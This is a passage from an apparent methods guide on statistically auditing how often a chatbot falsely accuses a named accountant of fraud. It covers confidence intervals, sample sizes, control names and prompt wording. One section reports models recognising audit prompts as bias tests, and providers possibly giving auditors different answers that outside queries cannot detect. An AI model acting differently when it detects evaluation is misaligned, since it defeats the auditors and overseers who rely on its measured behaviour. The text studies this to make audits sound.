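For six assertions in 200, this gives 0.6% to 5.4%. The method works badly for rare claims because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate. An auditor who by chance sees too few assertions gets an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. With no assertions at all, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although 200 answers without the accusation don't prove that the chatbot never makes it. The interval is also symmetrical, although the true rate can be much further above an estimate near zero than below it.

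The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of six or more assertions in 200 is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of six or fewer is 2.5%. For Averdale, these limits are about 1.1% and 6.4%. Statistical software computes them as the 2.5% quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the 97.5% quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

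Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but calculates the uncertainty separately for each candidate rate instead of using the observed one. With z = 1.96, it is

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For Averdale, the result is about 1.4% to 6.4%. The table compares the three methods for samples of 200.

| Assertions in 200 answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
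|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.09% to 2.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 6 | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 6.4% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| 20 | 5.8% to 14.2% | 6.6% to 14.9% | 6.2% to 15.0% |

A larger sample doesn't always make the normal approximation more reliable. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often its interval includes a true rate of 0.5%. The figure is 94.5% with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592. This is because the interval for a single hit extends just above 0.5% with 591 trials and stops just below it with 592. About 15% of samples at that rate contain exactly one hit, which accounts for the drop.

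*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the normal approximation for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For rare accusations, the number of assertions is a better guide to whether the approximation is suitable than the number of answers, since even 592 answers contain only about three assertions at a rate of 0.5%. In simulations of small yes-or-no tests, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals from Wilson's method included the true value 95.3% of the time. The figure was 83.7% for a standard t-interval, which is closely related to the normal approximation, and 82.5% for the bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers. The bootstrap can't help when the sample contains no assertions, because every resample will contain none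 either.

In a dispute over a handful of assertions, the exact interval is worth its extra width because it includes the true rate at least 95% of the time. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because it often includes the true rate more than 95% of the time, and they prefer Wilson's interval. That is good advice for most tests, but when the true rate is about 0.18 ÷ n, Wilson's interval includes it only about 84% of the time, because a single assertion pushes the lower limit too high. After one assertion in 200 answers, Wilson's lower limit is seven times the exact one.

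### When the accusation never appears

If none of the 200 answers accuses Averdale, the estimate is 0%, but the chatbot may still make the accusation now and then. With a true rate of p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

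p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, zero assertions in 200 answers still allow a rate of about 3/200, or 1.5%. (The table's 1.8% is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30 patients. Suzuki's five runs per prompt are far too few for the rule. By the exact formula, five identical verdicts rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

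The 1.5% is an upper limit and shouldn't be read as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as too pessimistic for comparing or combining risks. If an auditor asks one chatbot 100 times and another 1,000 times and neither makes the accusation, the limits are 3% and 0.3%, and they differ only because the auditor asked the second chatbot more often. Multiplying 1.5% by the number of people who ask about Averdale would also give an upper limit on how many read the accusation, which could be far higher than the likely number.

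### How many answers to collect

The same equation gives the sample size for an auditor who wants to see the accusation at least once. The chance of at least one assertion is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a claim appears in one answer in a thousand, an auditor needs 2,995 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After 1,000 answers, there is still a 37% chance that the auditor won't have seen it.

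Seeing the claim once typically takes far fewer responses than measuring its rate. To estimate the rate to within about a quarter of its value, the auditor needs to see the model assert the claim roughly 60 times, however rare the assertions are. The last column of the table uses this standard. For a true rate of 1%, the interval would typically be about 0.75% to 1.25%.

| True assertion rate | Answers for a 50% chance of at least one assertion | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance | Answers to estimate the rate to within about a quarter |
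|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 | 550 |
| 3% | 23 | 99 | 152 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 | 6,100 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 598 | 919 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 61,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 610,000 |

The bird flu study ran each prompt 30 times, which was reasonable for studying how much answers vary in general. That would be too few for Averdale, because an accusation that appears in 3% of answers would be missing from all 30 answers 40% of the time. The lowest rates in the table take many samples to estimate, and rates below about one in ten thousand require other methods.

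An auditor who hopes to show that a rate is low needs to allow for an occasional assertion. If none of 299 answers contains the assertion, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the true rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that none of 299 answers will contain the assertion, so most such audits would fail to show that the rate is below 1%. The auditor could plan for 473 answers and allow one assertion, or for 628 and allow two. Either plan gives the same confidence, provided the auditor chooses it beforehand.

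All these figures apply to one wording. Two hundred answers spread over 20 wordings can carry less information than 200 independent answers, because answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other.

### Stopping at the first accusation

Auditors looking for a false accusation often stop once they find it. If they then report one divided by the number of answers collected, they will overstate the rate on average, often by a lot. For example, an auditor who keeps asking about Averdale and first sees the accusation in the 40th answer would report a rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

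If N is the number of answers up to and including the first assertion, the chance that N equals n is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p. The average of the reported rate, 1/N, is then

Σ (1/n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p = p × ln(1/p) ÷ (1 − p)

With a true rate of 1%, the average reported rate is 4.7%. With a true rate of 0.1%, it is 0.69%, almost seven times too high. The excess comes from auditors who get the accusation early. One who sees it in the first answer reports 100%, and one who sees it in the second reports 50%. Those who wait for hundreds of answers report rates near zero, but these don't lower the average enough to compensate.

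The auditor can still calculate a correct interval from the 40 answers. The lower limit is the rate at which the accusation would appear within 40 answers only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which the first 39 would all be harmless only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 for the lower limit, and (1 − p)³⁹ = 0.025 for the upper limit

The interval for the true rate runs from 0.06% to 9.0%, or from one in 1,600 to one in 11, so the auditor learns little except that the chatbot can produce the accusation. The single figure is also biased, and no sensible correction exists, because the only unbiased estimate is 100% if the accusation comes in the first answer and 0% if it comes later.

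Sampling until the falsehood appears is useful if the auditor waits for several assertions. If the auditor decides beforehand to stop at the r-th assertion, where r is at least two, and it comes in answer N, then (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate. For example, if the sixth assertion comes in the 200th answer, the estimate is 5/199, or about 2.5%, rather than 6/200, or 3%. A simpler method is to fix the number of answers in advance and collect them all, whatever they contain. If an exploratory search has already produced the falsehood, the auditor can keep that answer as an example and start a new sample to estimate the rate.

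The upper limit after a run with no falsehoods remains valid under some kinds of early stopping. A simulation on the blog Decision Science News used true defect rates of 0.1% to 0.3% and stopped sampling halfway to the first defect. Almost all the upper limits from the rule of three were above the true rate, so they were too cautious.

Choosing which run to publish is worse. Suppose a provider tests the Averdale question in blocks of 50 answers, discards any block that contains the accusation, and publishes the first clean one. If the true rate is 3%, the provider has a 71% chance of getting "0 out of 50" within five blocks. Readers can't correct for this if they see only the clean block, so auditors should publish their stopping rule and every answer they collected, including those from abandoned runs.

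### What a prior adds

A Bayesian estimate combines the count with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the audit. The resulting posterior distribution lets the auditor say that, given the prior, the rate has a 95% probability of being in a certain range. A 95% confidence interval doesn't support that statement, because its 95% is how often intervals calculated the same way would contain the true rate over many audits.

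For yes-or-no data, the usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). After k assertions in n answers, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), whose average is

(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n)

The numbers a and b therefore act much like counts of assertions and other answers the auditor had already seen. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys prior, which sets both to one half and doesn't strongly favour any particular rate. For six assertions in 200, this prior gives a range of about 1.3% to 6.1%, close to Wilson's range. With this much data, the choice between mild priors makes little difference to the range.

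When the sample contains no assertions, the choice of prior matters a great deal. The table shows the results from four priors after 200 harmless answers about Averdale. The last two are invented, one for an auditor who expects such accusations to be very rare and one for an auditor who has seen the screenshot and suspects a high rate.

| Prior | Average rate before the audit | Average rate after 0 in 200 | Upper limit (95% probability that the rate is lower) |
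|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.25% | 0.95% |
| Sceptical, Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.25% |
| Suspicious, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 0.48% | 1.4% |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to be neutral, but one gives an average twice as high as the other. The sceptical auditor's limit was already 0.30% before the chatbot answered any questions, so its low value comes mostly from the prior and very little from the 200 answers. The suspicious auditor's prior is equivalent to only ten answers, so the data largely override it.

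*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such disagreements between supposedly neutral priors are a reason to use real background knowledge, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". This is persuasive for an auditor deciding privately whether more testing is worthwhile. Data on how often the same chatbot accuses comparable accountants would be a good basis for a prior. But in a dispute between Averdale and the provider, each side could choose a prior that suits it, so the auditor should lead with the raw count and the exact interval, and show any Bayesian result under several priors.

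## Matched control names and controlled queries

Six of the chatbot's 200 answers contained an accusation of fraud against Colin Averdale, which suggests a rate of about 3%. But the rate might be the same for any accountant, in which case the problem has little to do with him in particular. To find out, the auditor can put other people's names into the same question and compare the rates. Economists have long used similar comparisons to measure discrimination in hiring.

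### Identical résumés with different names

In early audit studies of hiring, researchers sent trained pairs of people, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that no training can make two people alike in everything an employer notices. The testers also knew the purpose of the study and may have acted in ways that helped produce the expected result, and the cost kept the number of pairs small. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead sent employers written applications from invented people, a method called a correspondence study.

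Between July 2001 and May 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 résumés. They adapted the résumés from real ones and sorted them by quality before adding names. They used birth records to find distinctively white and African-American first names, then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago for their impression of each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but not to many of the people they asked. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name to one résumé in each pair and a white-sounding name to the other.

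Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the others. Because the names were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute the gap of 3.2 percentage points to the names. The gap was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of work experience.

The study is much weaker evidence about any single employer. For 83% of the advertisements, nobody got a callback. Employers favoured the white-sounding names for 8.4% of the advertisements and the African-American-sounding names for 3.5%. An employer who called Greg but not Jamal may have discriminated, or may have chosen arbitrarily between two equal candidates.

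Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, dealt with this by applying to the same companies repeatedly. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large firms, covering up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name per pair. Black names lowered the chance of a reply within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points on average, from a base of about 25%. The gap varied between firms with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The researchers identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of mistaken identifications to 5%.

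### From many employers to one model

An audit of one chatbot resembles the study by Kline and colleagues more than the earlier one, but it can repeat each test far more often. A recruiter would notice 200 copies of the same résumé, but a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations can't detect the repetition, so the auditor can ask an identical question as often as the budget allows. Because all the answers come from one model, the result may not hold for any other.

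Names also have a different role in the hiring studies, where Lakisha and Jamal stand for a group and the researchers hope that any other name from that group would have had the same effect. Kline and colleagues checked this and found no significant differences between first names of the same race and sex. The Averdale audit instead tests for an effect specific to a single name.

The auditor also can't assign Averdale's name at random. Bertrand and Mullainathan could put "Emily" on any résumé, but Averdale's name is tied to whatever the model has learned about him, his namesakes and people with similar names. The comparison can show that the chatbot accuses him more often than it accuses similar people, but not why.

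### Choosing the control names

A control name should belong to someone the chatbot would probably describe in much the same way as Averdale, apart from the accusation. Profession matters because news stories about fraud trials mention accountants more often than florists. Region affects which courts and newspapers the chatbot associates with a person. A common name belongs to many people, some of whom may have convictions, so control names should be about as rare as "Colin Averdale".

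Fame affects the answers because a model has learned more about well-known people and guesses more about others. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, removed "Denzel Washington" from a list of otherwise ordinary test names because the actor has the same name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes an automated version of this check, which excluded notable people by comparing control names with Wikidata, a public database.

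For Averdale, the auditor could take a professional register, list the accountants with small practices in the East Midlands, and remove those with many more news mentions or much more common names. A computer would then draw 40 of the remaining names at random. The auditor should write down this procedure before asking any questions, since hand-picked controls could produce almost any result. The auditor must also check that none of the 40 has a fraud conviction, because otherwise some of the accusations could be true.

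Names that look alike to people can differ as input to a model. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, give the example of "Emily", which can be a single token, and "Emilee", which can be two. They examined nearly half a million first names in 12 tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, and found that only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12. They then compared 200 pairs of names with similar frequency, length and demographic associations. One name in each pair was a single token and the other was two or three. The models' internal probabilities for words such as "excellent" or "worried" differed systematically between the two kinds of name. This doesn't show that token count causes false accusations, and the researchers don't claim that it acts alone. But matching names by token count takes little effort when the auditor can find out the counts.

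The controls can be real or invented people. Real accountants are the better comparison, because the model's training data may include a little about each of them, as it may about Averdale. Invented names show what the chatbot produces when there are no facts about the person. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search systems, similarly used nonsense words. Swapping names changed the search scores substantially, but the study found only limited evidence that the effect was specific to the identities behind the names.

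When controls are real people or organisations, their names need protection, because publishing a table of false accusations against 40 accountants, for example, would spread the accusations. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, prints all 30 of its names, but these belong to fictitious applicants. An auditor with real controls can publish the selection procedure and show the names only to an independent checker.

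The auditor should use the same prompt for every name and query all the names over the same period. One way is to run 200 rounds, each with one question about Averdale and one about each control, in a new random order. If the auditor instead asked about Averdale on Monday and the controls on Tuesday, a change to the model on Monday night could look like an effect of his name.

### The accountant's results

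Suppose the auditor asks two questions, 200 times each, about Averdale and each of the 40 controls. The answers give these results:

| Question | Averdale | 40 controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is [name]?" | 6 of 200 (3%) | 0 of 8,000 (0%) | 3 points |
| "Was [name] convicted of fraud?" | 30 of 200 (15%) | 1,120 of 8,000 (14%) | 1 point |

When asked the neutral question, the model makes the accusation only about Averdale. If all 41 names shared the same low rate, the chance that all six accusations would be against him is about one in five billion. Something about his name, or what the model has learned to associate with it, makes the accusation more likely.

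The leading question produces far more accusations against Averdale, but also against the controls, which average 28 in 200. This shows that the question itself produces accusations against almost anyone. A newspaper that reported only Averdale's 15% would be accurate, but its readers would probably conclude that the chatbot was biased against Averdale.

Those 30 answers are still false statements about Averdale, and a client who reads one won't care that the model says similar things about other accountants. But the provider would need to change how the model answers questions that suggest a crime, whereas blocking or correcting one name might deal with the first pattern.

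The results from the leading question don't rule out an effect of Averdale's name either. With 200 answers about him, the 95% confidence interval for the one-point difference runs from about −4 to +6 points, and allowing for differences between the controls would widen it. That interval includes the three-point difference found with the neutral question.

### Why 40 controls can't give a p-value below 1/41

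The one-in-five-billion figure compares Averdale with a single rate shared by everyone. Real names may have different rates, and a few accountants in every hundred might have a false accusation of their own. A rank test allows for this by asking how unusual Averdale is among the names. The auditor ranks all 41 by their number of assertions and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls with at least as many assertions as the subject) ÷ (1 + number of controls)

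This p-value is the chance that Averdale would rank so high if nothing distinguished his name from the controls. Each of the 41 names would then be equally likely to rank first. For the neutral question, no control has six or more assertions, so p is 1/41, or 2.4%. For the leading question, suppose that 15 controls have 30 or more. Then p is 16/41, or 39%, and his result is unremarkable.

More answers can't lower the p-value below 1/41. Even if the chatbot accused Averdale in all 200 answers and never accused a control, he would still rank first out of 41. A lower p-value requires more names. The lowest possible p-value is 1% with 99 controls and 0.1% with 999. Spreading the same 8,200 answers over 164 names, with 50 answers each, would allow a p-value of 0.6%. But if the chatbot's true rate of accusing Averdale were 3%, there would be a 22% chance that none of his 50 answers contained the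 accusation.

The model may also make the false claim about other accountants, even though it made it about none of the 40 controls. By the exact version of the rule of three, up to about 7% of comparable accountants could have a rate as high as his, at 95% confidence.

Averdale also came to the auditor because the chatbot had already accused him, so the audit has to leave the original screenshot out of the count. Even with fresh answers, a high rank is partly expected, because people whom a chatbot often accuses are more likely to complain. The low p-value is evidence that his rate is unusual, but not that anyone singled him out.

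### Placebo claims and namesakes

Control names show whether the accusation is specific to Averdale. Placebo claims, which are other false statements about him, show whether the chatbot produces this falsehood more often than others. The auditor might choose a conviction for drink-driving, the loss of his professional licence and a career in county cricket. Testing these with the neutral question takes no extra queries, because coders can check the same 200 answers for every claim. If six answers mention fraud and none mentions the placebos, the fraud claim stands out. If each placebo also appears five or six times, the chatbot is probably inventing different details about him each time.

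Each leading question needs a matching control question, such as "Was Colin Averdale convicted of arson?" If 29 of 200 answers to the control question contain a false accusation, the chatbot is probably affirming whatever crime the question suggests.

The auditor should also include someone with a well-documented fraud conviction. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the conviction, or the grader misses the chatbot's mention of it, finding no fraud assertions about the controls would be very weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't make them.

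Confusion with a namesake needs a separate test. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) notes that major American credit agencies marked people's files as criminal because their names resembled those of criminals under government sanctions. The chatbot could similarly be confusing Colin Averdale with the Leeds builder of the same name, who does have a conviction.

To test this, the auditor can ask about "Colin Averdale, the accountant in Leicester", "Colin Averdale, the builder in Leeds" and an invented "Colin Averdale, the dentist in Truro". If the accusation is common for the builder and disappears for the accountant, the bare name was probably ambiguous, and the coders should check whether those six answers identified the right man. If it persists for the accountant, the model is attaching it to him despite the extra detail. If the model also says the dentist has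 a conviction, the name alone may be enough to produce it. Asking about similar names, such as "Colin Averdell" or "Martin Averdale", can show whether the surname prompts the accusation.

The details in the false answers also help explain the error. If all six give the court and year of the builder's real trial, confusion is by far the most likely explanation, whereas six different courts would suggest invention.

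### What name audits of language models have found

Most name audits of language models have studied groups rather than individuals. In an audit first released in 2024, Salinas and colleagues used 42 prompt templates that asked for advice or a prediction involving a named person, such as how much to offer for that person's bicycle. With 40 names and 100 repetitions of each combination, they collected 168,000 answers from GPT-4. The model suggested much lower offers for a bicycle or car when the seller had a name common among Black Americans, and across most scenarios the names of Black women got the least favourable answers. Most of the differences disappeared when the prompt included a reference number, such as the bicycle's estimated value. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

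*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested whether a result from charitable aid also held in other settings. In the original study, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, using job applications, loan files and emergency medical cases that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

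The order of the list mattered about as much as the names did. Candidates at the top of a list gained 0.094 standard deviations in the ranking, while the largest demographic effect on the same task was 0.049, and the difference between these effects could be due to chance. An auditor should therefore ask about one accountant per conversation, because a question such as "Which of these five accountants has a fraud conviction?" could produce accusations that depend on the order of the list.

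Vohra and Ravikiran also made a mistake that an auditor of Averdale could easily repeat. Changing the instructions appeared to reverse the gap between Black and white names, with a raw difference of −0.32 points, but the two groups had received different applications. When the researchers compared names on comparable applications, the effect shrank to −0.01. The same error could arise in the accountant's audit if requests failed more often for some names and the auditor dropped the failed requests.

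To learn what their test could detect, they added artificial disparities to the data. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell one of 0.10 from zero. Their null result is therefore good evidence against large effects in these tasks but not against small ones, and it doesn't show that the 2024 findings were wrong about GPT-4.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also found no difference that survived correction in the larger of their two studies, which made 1,386 comparisons. They recommend using several names per group, because with only one, a quirk of that name looks like an effect of the group. They also measured how often a model changes its answer to an identical prompt. An auditor can do the same by collecting two separate samples about Averdale. If the two samples differ from each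 other as much as his results differ from the controls' results, the audit is weak evidence that the model treats him differently.

One developer has run a test closer to the Averdale audit. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes attempts to make a family of open models invent lawsuits or damaging biographies for private people. The models refused in the vast majority of cases, but results varied widely between names and languages. With that much variation, one or two control names would be a poor guide to what is normal.

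### Can two names ever match?

Critics of the hiring studies argue that matched applicants can still differ in unrecorded ways. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that these differences can create false evidence of discrimination even when both groups are equally good on average. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains how.

Suppose employers interview anyone whose expected ability passes a threshold. The résumés are identical, but employers believe that the unseen part of ability varies more among white applicants, with a standard deviation of 1 against 0.8 for Black applicants. If the résumés fall one point short of the threshold, applicants need unusually high unseen ability to pass, and 16% of white applicants and 11% of Black applicants have it. If the résumés are one point above the threshold, 84% of white applicants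 and 89% of Black applicants pass. The apparent discrimination changes direction with the quality of the résumés, although employers apply the same threshold to everyone.

Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality. If a qualification raises expected ability equally in both groups, any difference in how strongly it affects callbacks reveals the difference in spread. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied this correction to ten earlier studies. The evidence of housing discrimination held up. In the job market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

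A similar problem can affect a chatbot audit. The controls' zeros for the neutral question may conceal weak links to fraud that a slightly more suggestive question would bring out. An auditor can look for these by asking questions that suggest wrongdoing to different degrees, much as Neumark varies the quality of résumés. (How the rate changes with wording is a subject in itself.)

The provider might also object that Averdale isn't like the controls. Suppose he gives talks on preventing fraud, and local newspapers often quote him on the subject. His name would then appear near the word "fraud" far more often than the control names do. This wouldn't excuse the chatbot, since the accusation would still be false and still about him. ChatGPT made a comparable mistake when it named Brian Hood as a guilty party in the scandal he had exposed. The explanation would change, though, if other accountants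 who speak about fraud also had a rate of 3%, because the fault would then affect fraud experts in general.

The best reply to such an objection is to run a second set of controls matched on the disputed point, ideally one that the provider has agreed to before sampling. The auditor can also recalculate the result leaving out each control in turn, as *AgentFairBench* does, to check that it doesn't depend on one odd name. Matching can't remove every difference, though. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely indicates just one attribute. It also warns that an association in a model doesn't show how the model will later treat the name. An auditor who finds that a model links "Averdale" with "fraud" therefore still needs to count how often it makes the accusation.

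### The conditions of each query

It is easiest to send thousands of questions through the developer interface, but Averdale's clients probably use the consumer app. The app may add its own system prompt, search the web or choose between several models. Young and Matthews found that such differences can matter far more than the name. Across 24 combinations of model and settings, the share of answers that gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. Some of this variation came from using different models, but the range is still a good reason not to assume that a rate from the developer interface applies to the app. The auditor can run the full comparison through the interface and then ask the neutral question about Averdale a few hundred times in the app.

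Where the service allows it, the auditor should take separate samples with search on and off. OpenAI, after all, responded to the Holmen case by making ChatGPT search for information about people. With search on, the auditor should save the pages each answer cites. If an answer cites an article about the builder's trial, the source of the error is fairly clear. Publicity can also contaminate the test, because a news story about Averdale's complaint would put his name and the accusation on the same page. It is best to finish sampling before going to the press.

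Location may affect the search results and the version of the service that a user gets, so an audit run from California might not show what people in Leicester read. The *Apertus 1.5* results suggest that the language of the question matters too. Averdale's own account would be a particularly bad choice for the audit, since his past conversations may mention his job, the accusation and his attempts to reproduce it.

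The auditor should query Averdale and the controls under the same conditions, such as location and search setting. If every request comes from Leicester with search on, that may raise or lower all the rates, but it won't by itself create a difference between the names. The published rates still apply only to those conditions, so the auditor should record the conditions for every answer.

### When the provider can recognise the test

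An audit also assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. A provider could easily spot an account that sends 8,200 nearly identical questions and treat it differently, either on purpose or through an automatic filter. The model itself may react to an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what these were for, the models described 89% of the undisguised requests and 2% of the disguised ones as tests of fairness or bias. Unlike a list of accountants and crimes, a single "Who is Colin Averdale?" looks like an ordinary question.

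Kline and colleagues left one or two days between pairs of applications to reduce the chance that employers would notice. A chatbot auditor can likewise spread the questions over time and several accounts, and have volunteers ask some of them from their own devices. Suppose the volunteers get six accusations in 200 answers and the auditor gets none in 200. If the true rates were equal, the chance that the volunteers would get all six would be about 1.5%. That difference would be worth investigating, though differences between the accounts could also explain it.

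Goyal, Cen and Ho studied the trade-off between access to the inside of a model and more queries in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. None of their three tasks involved claims about named people.

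The first task was to estimate how much a simple classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This task is the closest of the three to Averdale's audit because an assertion rate is also an average over a model's outputs. The result suggests that an outsider can measure the rate well by asking enough questions.

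In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's response with its response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. They improved only when they could see more of the model's calculations. The researchers chose the substitutes to look plausible, and a single yes or no contains much less information than a paragraph about an accountant. Even so, the result suggests that sending more questions from the same account may never reveal that the provider is giving auditors special answers.

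The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. The score is the chance that an auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no view of the models' internal layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and a view of one layer. But on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, even auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.67.

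For Averdale, internal access would be most useful for checking that the audited service is the one the public uses. Without it, the auditor has to rely on comparing answers from accounts that the provider has no reason to connect with the audit.

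## How the wording of the question changes the rate

When the auditor compared Averdale with other accountants, the chatbot accused him of fraud in 3% of its answers to "Who is Colin Averdale?" and in 15% of its answers to "Was Colin Averdale convicted of fraud?", though only the wording differed. A client might type either question or something quite different, so the auditor has to choose a set of wordings, and that choice can change the reported rate severalfold.

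### Four kinds of question

| Kind | Example | What a high rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Who is Colin Averdale?" | People who suspect nothing will read the accusation |
| Topical | "Can I trust Colin Averdale with my company's accounts?" | People making ordinary checks will read it |
| Leading | "Was Colin Averdale convicted of fraud?" | The chatbot confirms the accusation to people who already suspect it |
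| Adversarial | "Write a news report about Colin Averdale's fraud conviction." | Someone who wants to spread the accusation can use the chatbot to do it |

A topical question raises a nearby subject, such as honesty or complaints, without mentioning fraud. If the chatbot makes the accusation in reply to a neutral or topical question, the chatbot has introduced it, whereas a leading question already contains it. Some leading questions only suggest the crime, while others, such as "How long was Colin Averdale's prison sentence for fraud?", take it for granted. An adversarial prompt is a deliberate attempt to make the chatbot state the falsehood.

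The auditor can't infer one of these rates from another. A model might refuse to write the fake news report but still confuse Averdale with the builder in Leeds when a client asks who he is.

Testers also define "neutral" and "leading" differently. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) treats "did this happen?" as neutral and "why did this happen?" as leading, so by that definition "Was Colin Averdale convicted of fraud?" would be neutral. That suits claims already in the news, which people ask about directly. But hardly anyone has heard the accusation against Averdale, so a question that mentions it introduces an accusation that most clients' questions wouldn't.

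### Building the prompt set

The ideal source of questions would be the logs of what people ask about Averdale, but only the provider has them. An outside auditor has to assemble a substitute from several imperfect sources.

Search suggestions are one of them. The auditor can type Averdale's name into a search engine from a logged-out browser in Leicester, add each letter of the alphabet in turn, and record the suggested endings. If his name is too obscure to produce any, the auditor can borrow endings such as "reviews" or "complaints" from the suggestions for better-known accountants. Some suggestions will be hostile. For example, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to the names of two Munich publishers, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

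Averdale could also ask clients and acquaintances to donate the exact questions they have typed about him. These are useful because people really asked them. But people who saw the accusation are more likely to reply, so the donated wordings may produce it unusually often. The auditor should ask for all questions about Averdale, whatever the chatbot answered, then put them to the chatbot again and count only the new answers.

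Journalists ask more pointed questions, such as "What is known about the fraud case against Colin Averdale?" Readers may copy a question that a newspaper has printed, which is a good reason to include it in the audit.

Paraphrases are the easiest wordings to produce, because a language model can write hundreds of them. Someone has to check each one, since "Was he convicted?" can easily turn into "When was he convicted?", which presupposes the conviction. Twenty paraphrases of one question also show only how sensitive the chatbot is to rewording, and don't cover the other things clients might ask.

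Before sampling, the auditor should write down every wording with its source, kind and weight, and should keep some wordings private until the audit is over. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, those queries no longer produced an AI summary in Bing. A provider that sees the whole list could block those exact questions and leave similar ones unchanged. Bang and colleagues generate new test questions for each run of their benchmark to keep models from learning a fixed set during training.

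### How readily models accept a false premise

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 true and false claims from medicine, science and Wikipedia into questions with five strengths of presupposition. In the paper's example, the weakest version asks whether the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile, and the strongest demands a report confirming that it does. A model graded whether each answer agreed with the claim. The table shows how often three of the models contradicted the false claims.

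| How strongly the prompt assumes the claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | GPT-OSS 20B, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
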